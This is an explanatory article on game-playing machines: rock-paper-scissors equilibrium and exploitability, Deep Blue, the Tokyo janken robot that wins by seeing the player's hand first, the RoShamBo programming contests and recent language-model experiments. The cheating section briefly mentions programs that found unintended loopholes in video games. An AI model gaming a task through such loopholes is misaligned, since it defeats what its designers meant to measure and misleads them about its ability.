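# Machines that beat people at games of chance and strategy, and what their wins show about AI capability

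## What winning a game can measure

Machines have played games against people since 1914, when the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a device that could force checkmate with king and rook against a lone king. Programs have since beaten champions or leading professionals at backgammon, chess, poker, Go and the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and a robot in Tokyo plays rock-paper-scissors without losing. By late 2026, language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) could work out unfamiliar games that nobody had explained to them.

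Games suit researchers because the rules fix the legal moves and the end of play, and because a record of wins and losses leaves little room for dispute. It is harder to determine what a win shows about the winner. *Learning to Play*, Plaat's (2026) textbook on game-playing programs, attributes much of the excitement after a famous win to spectators judging machines as they would people. A person has to be very clever to play Go at the top level, and would probably do well at other demanding things, so spectators assume the same of a machine that plays at that level. The match score cannot show whether they are right.

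### Chance, hidden information and simultaneous moves

A game of chance is one whose outcome depends partly on random events such as dice rolls or dealt cards, though courts often reserve the term for games decided mostly by luck. A game has imperfect information when players cannot see everything that matters, such as an opponent's cards. Backgammon involves chance but not imperfect information, because both players see the whole board and every roll of the dice. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software library of games for research, therefore classes it as a game of perfect information with chance events.

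In some games the players also move at the same time. Lanctot and Lockhart's group treat this as a form of imperfect information, using rock-paper-scissors as their example. One player could write a choice on paper and lay it face down, and the other could then do the same before they turn both papers over. The players would now be moving in turn, but the game would be the same because the second player still couldn't see what the first one chose.

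*Jeopardy!* mixes all of this. Three contestants face a board of 30 squares, each hiding a clue. After the host reads a clue aloud, the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. A few squares are "Daily Doubles", where only the contestant who picked the square may answer, after staking part of their score. On the final clue, everybody writes down a secret wager. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues designed the wagering and buzzing strategies for Watson, IBM's quiz machine. In *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014), they found the game much harder to simulate than chess or checkers because it involves so much hidden information and language.

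| Game | Chance | Imperfect information | Simultaneous moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | None in the rules | The other player's current choice | Yes |
| Backgammon | Dice | No | No |
| *Jeopardy!* | In effect, through the clues and the places of the Daily Doubles | Unopened clues, rivals' knowledge, final wagers | The buzzer and the final wager |
| Poker | Dealt cards | Opponents' cards | No |
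| Go | None | No | No |

A game with no chance or hidden information has a perfect way to play. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, explained that every chess position is either a forced win for one side or a draw, if both play correctly. A perfect player would need neither luck nor any idea of the opponent's character. But chess is too large for a machine to find perfect play by checking every continuation. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) estimates that there are 10<sup>120</sup> possible continuations from the opening position, so a machine checking a million a second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Checkers, with about 10<sup>18</sup> positions, was just small enough for researchers to solve, and perfect play leads to a draw. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> positions. Rock-paper-scissors has only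 three moves, and all of its difficulty comes from the other player.

### Being unbeatable and winning

If a round of rock-paper-scissors scores 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the expected value of a choice is its average score over many rounds. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, paper has an expected value of *r* − *s*, rock of *s* − *p*, and scissors of *p* − *r*. These add up to zero, so a player who picks each move at random a third of the time averages zero against anybody. This player can't be beaten on average, but also can't win on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock.

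Two players who both choose this way are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The same sum shows that unless *r*, *p* and *s* are all equal, at least one of the three expected values is above zero, and the opponent can gain by playing that move. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) notes that the equilibrium strategy is the only one in the game that nobody can exploit.

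If someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, playing paper against them gains 0.25 points a round on average, rock gains nothing and scissors loses 0.25. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy. A strategy's exploitability is how much an opponent who knows the strategy could win against it on average. The half-rock strategy has an exploitability of 0.25 a round, while always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because scissors would win every round. Playing the best response less often reduces the gain and the exploitability in the same proportion. For example, someone who plays paper in a randomly chosen tenth of the rounds and the equilibrium strategy in the rest gains 0.025 a round against the half-rock player and has an exploitability of 0.1.

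The two aims lead to different results in tournaments. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues ran 43 programs against one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. Uniformly random play, which is the equilibrium strategy, averaged zero. The most successful program averaged about 288 points a match. A program that always played rock lost an average of about 610 points a match, and it lost all 1,000 rounds against its toughest opponent. Tesauro and colleagues note more generally that an equilibrium for such a game is trivial to compute but not enough to win a tournament, because the winners are programs that work out what their opponents are doing.

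How much this matters varies from game to game. In backgammon or chess, a program can aim for the best move, since a weak opponent's errors badly hurt their own chances anyway. It matters more in poker. A specialised program can compute a strategy close to equilibrium by playing against itself and will then profit from many human mistakes, but it gives up further winnings if it ignores an opponent who bluffs too often.

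Exploitability is also hard to measure in large games. Nobody can compute the exact best response to a Go program, so the 2020 paper *Approximate exploitability* trains a second program to beat the first and measures how much it wins. This method can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, since a better attacker might have found one. The choice of attacker mattered even in rock-paper-scissors. When Lanctot and Schultz's group used the most damaging of the 43 existing programs as the attacker, it won 316 points a match on average, while learning programs that trained for millions of matches against one particular victim won 420.

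### Luck and the number of games

Winning a ten-game match six to four is weak evidence that the winner is the better player. A player who is no better than the opponent, with an even chance in each game, will win six or more of the ten about 38% of the time. A clearly better player, with a 60% chance in each game, will still fail to win a majority about 37% of the time.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average taken from a limited number of games. For a win rate *w* over *n* independent games, it is the square root of *w*(1 − *w*)/*n*. If the true rate is 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points after ten games, 5 after a hundred and 1.5 after a thousand. Halving it takes four times as many games. The same applies to the constant-paper player, whose expected gain of 0.25 a round is about one standard error after ten rounds and three after a hundred.

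Some games take many more matches than others to show which player is better. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, rated large numbers of human players with the Elo system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the chance of winning. They then took a player one standard deviation better than the opponent, a fairly ordinary gap among regular players, and calculated how many matches the better player needs for a more than 75% chance of winning over half of them. The answer was one match for Go, three for chess, 89 for backgammon and 105 for two-player poker. The size of the contrast depends partly on their data, because the poker came from online tournaments with a $3.50 entry fee and the backgammon from a gaming website, and players elsewhere may differ more or less in strength. A machine far stronger than any human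 would also need fewer matches to show it, but a short match at backgammon or poker is still much weaker evidence of skill than a match of the same length at Go.

### Narrow skill, general intelligence and the example of chess

Narrow skill is competence at one task or a small family of tasks, while general intelligence is the ability to become competent at many different tasks, including new ones. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure general intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts one of them, a system's expected performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle carry out, or at least a very broad set of them. Any single game is only one of the many tasks in that average. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard and tests ten areas of ability. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%,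 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer a profile of abilities to a single score. They name ten mental faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would rate a system against the range of adult human performance in each. A profile can show that a machine outperforms nearly everyone in one faculty and falls below the median in another. An earlier Google DeepMind scheme, summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), also rates performance separately from generality, and classifies the Go program AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

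Early researchers had reason to hope that skill at chess would come with general intelligence, because people had long taken chess as a sign of it. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces the fascination with chess machines back to the Mechanical Turk, an automaton of 1770 that beat Napoleon and had a human player hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe deduced that the Turk hid a person because it sometimes lost and he thought a real machine would always win, but Shannon pointed out that a real machine could lose too.

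Shannon chose chess partly for practical reasons. The moves and the goal are sharply defined, the problem is neither trivial nor too hard to solve, and a board of discrete squares suits a digital computer. He also observed that people generally think skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow their definition of it. He thought work on chess programs might also help with other problems, including telephone routing, translation and logical deduction. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon later went further, writing that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor".

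IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) recorded this as the first match a computer had won against a reigning champion. Many commentators promptly took the second of Shannon's options, saying that Deep Blue searched blindly through millions of move sequences and understood nothing. The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought this was a bad argument for a correct conclusion. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) argues that any explanation of intelligence will have to build it from small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a brain's neurons understand no more than a chess chip does. McDermott called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent because its abilities were so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won.

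John McCarthy, a founder of the field, was more disappointed than impressed. In *AI as Sport* (1997), his review of a history of computer chess for *Science*, he recalled that the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had in 1965 called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to learn about heredity in general. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for racing: "we would have very fast fruit flies." Programmers had dropped methods that resembled human thought, such as reasoning by analogy with an earlier position, because raw computing power won more tournaments. Ensmenger agrees that the tournaments produced little fundamental theory.

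### Questions to put to a win

The 1997 match is a good place to try out the questions that any machine's win ought to face.

To keep the contest equal, Burnell and colleagues ask that people and machines work from the same instructions, answer in the same format and have the same tools. They list response speed separately from the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware. A machine that wins by being quicker has therefore shown a real but limited capability. Deep Blue and Kasparov played by the same rules, but the two sides had unequal information about each other. Decades of Kasparov's games were in print, while IBM withheld the machine's logs from him during the match. McDermott thought withholding them was fair, since handing them over would have been like bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy.

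Six games were too few to show whether Deep Blue or Kasparov was the stronger player. Deep Blue won two, Kasparov won one and three were drawn. If the two had been equally strong, Deep Blue would still have won at least two of the three decisive games half the time. Later machines were clearly stronger than the best human players, and in 2018 Kasparov wrote that a chess app on a phone may be stronger than Deep Blue was.

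A win shows that a machine can beat the replies its opponent tried, which may not include the best one. Kasparov had only six games to find a weakness in a machine whose recent play he could not study beforehand. A strategy can hold up against strong opponents for years if none of them tries the reply that beats it.

A high score may reflect only practice at the task, rather than skill that would carry over to another game. For this reason, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet denies that benchmark scores measure intelligence at all. McCarthy proposed testing chess programs with a small change to the game, a board 8 squares by 32. He judged that people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, because they split a position into regions and think about each in turn. The programs of 1997 treated the board as a whole, so they would no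 longer have been able to search deeply on the wider one.

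## The Tokyo robot that never loses at rock-paper-scissors

In June 2012 a laboratory at the University of Tokyo posted a video of a robot hand playing rock-paper-scissors, or janken in Japanese, against a person. The robot won every round. Masatoshi Ishikawa, the engineer who runs the laboratory, had already built a robot that dribbled a ball and another that hit any pitch in the strike zone. According to ABC News Radio's *Japanese Robot Never Loses Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2012), a Japanese television station had asked him for something "easier to understand".

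The laboratory showed a faster version in 2013 and a third version in 2015, and advertises a winning rate of 100%. A camera watches the person's fingers, a computer works out which shape they are forming, and the robot's hand makes the shape that beats it, all without any strategy.

### One round in milliseconds

In *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System*, Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa (2015) timed a round by filming it at 3,000 frames a second. The person took about 60 milliseconds (ms) to form a shape. The robot's fingers began to move about 30 ms after the person's did and finished within another 30 ms, so both hands completed their shapes at almost the same time.

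The computer turns each picture into pure black and white, finds the tip of a finger, and scans along a line a few pixels back from the tip. It counts the changes between black and white along that line to work out the number of fingers, and so the shape. It repeats this every 2 ms, and can identify the shape before the person has finished making it. Motors then move the robot's three fingers into the winning shape. The procedure doesn't use any information from earlier rounds.

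News reports gave a simpler timeline. In *Japanese robot wins Rock, Paper, Scissors every time*, McLeod (2013) reports that the person takes 60 ms, and the robot takes 1 ms to recognise the move and 20 ms to respond. The 1 ms figure also appears in the laboratory's description, which Boing Boing (2015) reprinted, but the systems in the laboratory's two janken papers took a reading only every 2 ms. Published times for the robot hand's movement range from 20 to 30 ms, and the robot wins with any of these timings.

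Ishikawa told ABC News Radio that the robot "can move 33 times faster than humans". The figure seems to refer to vision, since in the same interview he compared a camera that processes 1,000 frames a second with a human eye that manages 30 at most. By the laboratory's own timings, the robot's hand moves only two or three times as fast as a person's.

The first two versions of the robot differed mainly in speed. The first completed its shape 20 ms after the person, according to the BBC's *Superfast rock-paper-scissors robot 'wins' every time*, and the second finished at almost the same time as the person. But the camera was fixed, and players had to hold their hand directly in front of it.

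The third version follows the player's hand as it moves. Ito, Sueishi and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking and Recognition of a Human Hand in Dynamic Motion*, describe a pair of small mirrors that steer the camera's view across 60 degrees and can turn it by 40 degrees in 3.5 ms. This keeps the hand in the centre of the picture even when the player swings an arm. A projector lights a reflective sheet behind the player, so the hand appears as a dark silhouette. Because the hand may be at any angle, the computer counts fingers around a circle centred on the palm. A closed hand is rock, two fingers are scissors, and four or more are paper. The threshold for paper is four because the thumb sometimes misses the circle.

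With better tracking, the system could recognise a shape before the player's arm had swung down, so the robot would have shown its own shape too early. Ito and colleagues therefore made the computer also measure the angle of the player's arm and hold the robot's response until that angle passed a set value. The laboratory's announcement, which Kotaku quoted, listed better synchronisation with the human hand among the improvements.

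Ito and colleagues conclude that people can't see the robot's delay, because 2 ms of image processing and 20 ms of movement add up to 22 ms, less than the 30 ms they give as the limit for noticing a delay after a sudden event. This conclusion is less well supported than the timings, because neither paper reports asking players what they saw, and the reference for the 30 ms is a 1943 study of anaesthetised cats. Spectators do seem to miss the delay, though. The Christian Science Monitor's *Robot beats human at rock, paper, scissors. Every time* described the first version's lag as barely perceptible even in video slowed to a fiftieth of its speed.

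### Choosing second

Choosing second gives the robot an advantage only because it sees its opponent's move first. A player who can't see the other's move has three options, while one who can see it can plan a response to each of the three possible moves, giving 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible plans. One of those plans wins every time, one ties every time and one loses every time.

Hiroshima University's *High-Speed Gesture Robot (RPS Robot)* is a similar machine that reads three marks on a black glove. Its engineers choose the result, and its makers filmed it always winning, always losing and always tying.

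No human strategy helps against such a machine. Even a player who uses the equilibrium strategy scores −1 in every round, because the robot responds to the actual move and not just to the probability of each move.

The robot wins by seeing its opponent's shape and playing the one that beats it, fast enough that the two moves look simultaneous. A machine that responded half a second late would also beat every shape it saw, but nobody would accept the result. The robot's winning rate stayed at 100% while the engineers cut the lag from 20 ms to almost nothing, so their progress has to be measured by the timings.

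Ito and colleagues write that the robot won 100% of the trials in their demonstration, but they don't say how many there were. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, since a player choosing at random would win ten rounds in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts. Occasional misreadings are harder to rule out. The usual standard error formula doesn't help, because it gives zero for any unbroken run of wins. A robot that failed in 14% of rounds would still have about a 5% chance of winning twenty in a row. Ruling out a 1% failure rate at the same 5% level would take about 300 straight wins.

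### Reacting and predicting

A player who responds to a choice the opponent is already showing is reacting, while one who relies on earlier evidence, such as the opponent's habits or arm swing, is predicting. Ishikawa said of his robot, "This has nothing to do with prediction." The BBC's report made the same distinction.

Krulwich (2012), in *Robot With Super Powers Plays Rock, Paper Scissors*, wrote that the robot's camera analyses the angle of the human's wrist, "which predicts our next move". This looks like a misreading of the laboratory's description, in which the robot turns its own wrist to follow the position of the player's hand. The third version of the robot does measure the angle of the player's arm, but only to decide when to show a shape, not which shape to show.

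People have habits when they play, and some programs win by finding them, but this robot doesn't use them and would beat a perfectly random player just as often. The Robot Report nevertheless introduced it by observing that people don't play randomly and so "can be studied and analyzed", and then described it as anticipating its opponent. In 2012, The Christian Science Monitor correctly contrasted the robot with an online program that looked for patterns in thousands of past games.

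The robot arguably makes a prediction, because it responds to a hand shape that is still incomplete. Hiroshima University describes its own machine as predicting the result of an unfinished movement, which is a fair use of the word. But the prediction covers only the last fraction of a second, when the fingers are already moving and the player has in effect chosen.

Actually predicting a throw from a player's movement is much less reliable. In *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions* (Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland, 2026), 38 pairs of people played 300 games each while motion-capture equipment recorded them. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict each throw from the motion of the wrist. It was right 47.6% of the time, against 33.3% for chance, and did about as well from the first swing of the arm as from the last. If its wrong predictions led equally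 often to ties and losses, a player who acted on them would gain about 0.21 points a round, compared with 1 for the Tokyo robot.

The people in the experiment benefited little from these cues. Their choices matched the model's recommended reply in 38.4% of the rounds they lost and only 33.1% of the rounds they won. Winning was more closely associated with adjusting to the results of earlier rounds. Keck and colleagues suggest that wrist movements are too noisy to rely on alone in a fast game with three options.

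### The screen test

McCarthy proposed testing chess programs by making a small change to the board. A similar test for the janken robot could put a screen between the two hands and remove it once both players have chosen. A person could still play by the same rules and exploit the same habits in an opponent.

The laboratory's papers report no such test, but the robot's design makes the likely outcome fairly clear. The third version usually holds its hand in the rock position until a control signal arrives, so with no hand in view it would presumably keep playing rock. It would then win as often as it lost, on average, against someone choosing at random, and lose every time to someone who noticed the pattern.

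The engineers could fix this by having the robot pick at random when it can't see its opponent's hand. Random play is the equilibrium strategy, but it only breaks even on average. To do better from behind a screen, the robot would need a program that predicts its opponent's moves.

Sealed choices would have the same effect as a screen. If both players wrote down their move or pressed a hidden button before either hand opened, a fast camera would capture nothing useful. Some human contests already guard against the same advantage. The rules of a tournament at McKendree University let players close their eyes or look at the opponent's face, but not at the opponent's hand.

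Psychologists have also blindfolded human players. In *Automatic imitation in a strategic context* (2011), Cook, Bird and colleagues compared matches in which both players wore blindfolds with matches in which only one did. When both were blindfolded, draws were about as frequent as chance predicts. The researchers concluded that players who can see tend to copy their opponent's gesture unintentionally, which would produce extra draws rather than wins. This small effect is disputed. *Is there evidence for automatic imitation in a strategic context?* (2012) reports a replication and a re-examination of the original analyses, neither of which supported the conclusion.

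### Cheating, and what the speed is for

Many reporters called the robot a cheat. Peralta (2012), in *Puny Humans*, called it "an incredibly fast cheater", and the BBC explained that it technically cheats because the rules require both players to act at the same time. Ishikawa disagreed, telling VOA that the robot makes its shape only one millisecond after the person and that the human eye is too slow to see the difference.

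The BBC's figure for that first version was 20 ms, but either number concedes the point about the rules. Ishikawa's defence is that nobody can notice the robot choosing second, while the rule is that nobody may do so. As a contestant, then, the robot breaks the game. (Watson's speed on the *Jeopardy!* buzzer raises a milder question, because the buzzer is at least meant to be a race.)

Cheating usually also involves deception, and here that charge is weaker. The laboratory describes the robot as an example of "human-machine cooperation systems" and explains that it looks at the player's hand before it moves. The engineers built this loophole on purpose, unlike the unintended ones that some programs have found in video games. A player who hadn't read the explanation could still be badly misled about what the machine can do.

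The robot is a good demonstration of speed. It shows that a camera, a computer and a mechanical hand can together respond to a person within about 22 ms, and the laboratory has since used that ability for other tasks. Yamakawa, Matsui and Ishikawa (2021) write in *Development of a Real-Time Human-Robot Collaborative System* that the janken robot led them to think fast robots could work directly with people. In their experiment, a person and a robot hand hold the same small board. A camera measures the board's position 1,000 times a second, and the hand adjusts to keep it level however the person moves it. The person and the robot together fit a hole in the board over a fixed steel peg whose radius is 0.025 mm smaller than the hole's.

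The researchers reused the fast sensing and the fast hand for this task, but they had to replace the finger-counting program with new software that follows the corners of the board. Yamakawa and colleagues argue that most other groups have approached such work in the opposite order, using machine learning and prediction to make a robot accurate and then struggling to make it fast.

Fast reaction alone won't be enough for every task. Yamakawa Lab's poster *High-speed Robot Beyond Human* (2026) includes a plan to use high-speed cameras to help vehicles respond when a pedestrian steps out of a blind spot. Sethu Vijayakumar, a roboticist at Edinburgh University, told the BBC in 2013 that even a millisecond's delay may be too much when avoiding an accident. He said a machine in that situation has to combine fast reaction with fast prediction, using game theory and patterns of behaviour.

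## Programs that win at rock-paper-scissors by predicting the opponent

A machine can win at rock-paper-scissors without seeing its opponent's hand, because people have habits it can exploit. MIT Technology Review's *How to win at rock paper scissors* (2014) describes an experiment in which players who had just won tended to repeat their move, while players who had just lost tended to go to the next move in the order rock, paper, scissors. Someone who lost with rock, for example, would often play paper next. Whether the opponent won or lost the last round, the best reply to these habits is the move that neither player made in it.

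### Mind-reading machines at Bell Labs

Two machines at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, exploited habits of this kind in the 1950s. They played matching pennies against people, a game in which each player chooses heads or tails. The machine won if its choice matched the person's, and the person won if the choices differed.

David Hagelbarger built his machine from electrical relays. His 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, explains that a telephone company has to serve large numbers of people whose needs keep changing, and that a computer that adjusted itself to those changes could be valuable. Claude Shannon then built a simpler machine, which he described in a 1953 memo titled "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". According to Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine secretly makes its guess,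 and then the person moves a lever left or right. The machine scores a point if it guessed right, and the person scores a point if it guessed wrong.

Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether the person won the play before last, whether they then changed their choice, and whether they won the last play. For each situation, it recorded whether the person repeated or changed their choice the last two times it came up. Two yes-or-no entries per situation, or sixteen in all, are enough to store this. If the person had done the same thing both times, the machine guessed that they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. For example, suppose someone wins with left, stays with left and loses. If they changed their choice the last two times this situation came up, the machine guesses that they will switch to right.

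Boing Boing found an online version very difficult to beat. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* recreated both machines in software and confirmed the common claim that Shannon's beats Hagelbarger's despite being simpler. The researchers' own basic predictor beat both. This ranking may not hold against people, because a relay machine's patterns of play differ from a person's.

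### The 1999 programming competition

In September 1999 Darse Billings of the University of Alberta ran the first international competition for programs that play rock-paper-scissors, also called RoShamBo. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. A program could see both sides' earlier moves in the match, but it didn't know who its opponent was and kept no memory of earlier matches. Billings (1999) wrote in *RoShamBo Programming Competition* that the intention was to predict the opponent's next move "even while they're trying to do the same to you".

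Billings scored the programs in two ways. A round-robin counted the size of each win, which favoured programs that beat weak opponents by the widest margins. An "evolutionary" format eliminated the lowest finishers in stages, so the winner had to beat other strong programs, if only narrowly. Billings barred entries that only played at random, and told contestants that such a program was sure to finish in the middle anyway.

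Random play is safe only if the opponent can't reproduce the random numbers. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation. Nostradamus, a program by Tim Dierks, reconstructed the random player's calculation and predicted its every move, scoring 100%. Billings jokingly declared Nostradamus the winner of an unofficial class and kept it out of the real contest.

In the online discussion before the contest, Mark Zwicker argued that no such program should be able to beat a human. He wrote that a person could lose 50 rounds on purpose by alternating rock and paper, then win the next hundred or more once the program had learned the pattern. Perry Friedman, who had put two rock-paper-scissors programs online, replied without giving totals that they beat most people and did better the longer someone played. He attributed this to people being bad at playing randomly, since most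 won't play rock ten times in a row.

Players would rarely choose rock ten times in a row, so their reluctance to repeat a move even once is a more useful weakness. If a player never repeats and has just played scissors, paper can't lose, because it beats rock and ties with paper. If the player chooses rock and paper equally often, playing paper gains half a point a round on average.

### How Iocaine Powder second-guesses its opponent

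The winner was Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder, named after the poison in a battle of wits in *The Princess Bride*. According to a results report quoted by Boing Boing (2002), it won all 25 of the open tournaments and finished first in each of six further sets of 25 among the best programs.

Bozsolik's *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo* lists the program's three basic predictors, which are quite ordinary. The first counts the opponent's moves and predicts the most frequent one. The second looks for earlier sequences of rounds that resemble the last few and predicts whatever the opponent usually played next, giving more weight to longer sequences. The third guesses at random.

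After forecasting the opponent's move, the program also allows for the opponent predicting its reply. If it forecasts rock, the obvious reply is paper. But an opponent who expects paper will play scissors, so the program should play rock. An opponent who expects rock will play paper, so the program should play scissors. One more step leads back to paper, so there are only three replies to consider, which Bozsolik labels P.0, P.1 and P.2.

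A person can work through a simplified version by hand. The program finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the opponent's last two moves and predicts that the opponent will repeat the move that followed. If that pair hasn't occurred before, it searches for the last move alone. It then plays whichever of the three replies would have scored best so far, starting with P.0.

Suppose the opponent opens with rock, paper, scissors, rock. The pair scissors–rock is new, but paper followed the rock in round 1, so the program forecasts paper for round 5. The opponent plays paper, and the program wins with scissors. From round 6 the opponent works out each forecast and plays to beat P.0. Each reply's running score is in brackets.

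| Round | Forecast | Opponent plays | P.0 | P.1 | P.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Paper | Paper | Scissors wins (1) | Paper ties (0) | Rock loses (−1) |
| 6 | Scissors | Paper | Rock loses (0) | Scissors wins (1) | Paper ties (−1) |
| 7 | Paper | Rock | Scissors loses (−1) | Paper wins (2) | Rock ties (−1) |
| 8 | Paper | Rock | Scissors loses (−2) | Paper wins (3) | Rock ties (−1) |

The program loses round 6 because P.0 is ahead at that point. It then switches to P.1 and wins rounds 7 and 8. The forecasts are wrong in all three rounds, but the errors are consistent, so the program can still use them to win.

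If the opponent now began to beat P.1, the program would lose two more rounds before P.2 drew level. If P.1 had been winning for hundreds of rounds, the switch would take far longer. Iocaine Powder therefore also compares its strategies over different stretches of the past, such as the last 1,000, 100 or 10 rounds, and uses whichever stretch has worked best. This partly counters Zwicker's trick, because a planted pattern soon drops out of the shorter stretches.

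Three more replies deal with an opponent running the same kind of predictor. Iocaine Powder swaps the two players' histories to forecast its own next move. If that forecast is rock, it expects the opponent to play paper and replies with scissors. The other two replies each assume that the opponent has anticipated the one before. When every forecast fails, random guessing has the best record, so the program falls back on it. It can still fall behind slowly while it searches for a better strategy, but a stronger predictor can't easily build a large lead.

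Jakob Mandelson's Phasenbot came second in 1999. According to a comment in its code, quoted in the MetaFilter forum discussion *Iocaine Powder* (2019), second-guessing stops being worthwhile after the first couple of steps. If no basic predictor fits the opponent, the extra layers make the choice "so subtle as to be effectively random". Bozsolik also points out that Iocaine Powder does nothing to disguise its own play, so a program written specifically to beat it would probably succeed. Iocaine Powder finished third at the second competition, in July 2000, according to ICGA's *Roshambo*. The winner was Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, which extended Egnor's design with more predictors.

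### Newer programs against the old field

Greenberg and Iocaine Powder were still the two best of the 43 programs when Lanctot and colleagues ran them against one another more than twenty years later. Many of the other programs were easy to predict. A neural network could predict the competition entries' moves with 48% to 94% accuracy, depending on the program.

The researchers also tried a language model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, with no training on the game. They gave it the moves so far as text and played whatever beat the move it rated most likely for the opponent. The largest version ranked fourth on a score that subtracted each player's worst average loss from its average winnings. The smallest version did very badly, scoring −213.

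In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write complete programs. In each of 20 steps, Gemini had to write a program that would beat a mixture of its earlier ones. In one version, it could revise a losing program up to ten times. In another, a system called AlphaEvolve used a language model to produce many variants and kept developing the ones that scored best.

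| Player | Average points per 1,000-round match | Average loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (2000) | 288 | 4 |
| Program trained on the 43 opponents (2023) | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder (1999) | 255 | 5 |
| Chinchilla, largest version | 201 | 46 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 193 | 67 |
| Gemini's programs, up to ten revisions | 160 | 38 |
| Gemini's programs with AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 |
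| Uniformly random play | 0 | 9 |

The random player's loss of 9 is due to chance, so the losses of 4 and 5 mean little. The averages make every program look a little stronger than it is, because the field includes programs that always play rock or follow the digits of pi.

The program in second place used reinforcement learning, which means adjusting behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. It had practised against the same opponents it later faced. A related program averaged 220 points against opponents it had trained on, but only 120 to 130 against ten it hadn't met. Gemini's programs had no such practice, and Hennes and colleagues explain that their method gave little reward for exploiting weak opponents, since weak programs soon dropped out of the mixture. The low scores in the table therefore partly result from what the researchers asked for. They are also scores for models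 from 2025 or earlier.

### People and language models against the same 15 bots

Unlike these contests, *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people, using games that both played against the same simple programs, or bots. The human games came from an experiment that Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul published in 2024, with 411 people and 129,087 choices. The breakdown by bot adds up to 496 games, so the exact size of the human sample is a little unclear. Wang and colleagues collected games from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. Each model played every bot 20 times, for a total of 90,000 choices per model.

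Each game lasted 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie, and −1 for a loss. Random play is still the equilibrium under this scoring. The researchers compared players by how often they won, and a random player wins a third of the time.

Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule in 90% of rounds. The easy ones step through the three moves in order or respond in a set way to the other player's last move. Two medium ones choose a move based on whether they won, lost or tied the last round. The hardest also uses how it changed its own move the time before, which gives nine situations, about as many as Shannon's machine tracked. The other eight bots adapt. Each counts some pattern in the other player's moves and plays whatever beats the most likely next move.

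Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 all won more often than people did, but GPT OSS 120B did not. People did well against the easy bots. Against the two medium bots that choose each move based on the last result, people and GPT OSS 120B won only about as often as they would by chance, while the three stronger models did better. Against the hardest fixed bot, people and all four models were close to chance.

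The stronger models' main advantage was that they reached a nearly optimal win rate much earlier in the game than people, who were winning at a similar rate by the end. Wang and colleagues plot win rates over the 300 rounds but don't calculate how many rounds sooner the models got there. GPT OSS got worse as the game went on, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of a long record of past rounds.

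The adaptive bots were harder for both people and models to beat. Against the two hardest bots, people and GPT OSS won less than a third of the time, so the bots were successfully predicting their moves. The three stronger models won slightly more than a third of the time.

This was a large change for language models in a short time. Wang and colleagues contrast it with a 2024 study by Fan and others, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play against simple bots, and GPT-4 could do some basic prediction but still played worse than people. Those games lasted only ten rounds, which left little time to find a pattern, so better models may not account for the whole difference.

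In every round, the models received a written list of all the moves and results so far. People saw the two moves and the result after each round, along with the instructions and a count of their progress, and had to remember the rest. The comparison with people therefore did not meet Burnell and colleagues' condition that people and machines should have the same tools, and someone with a notepad might have found the patterns sooner. The human results are also averages, and Wang and colleagues expect that expert players would do better.

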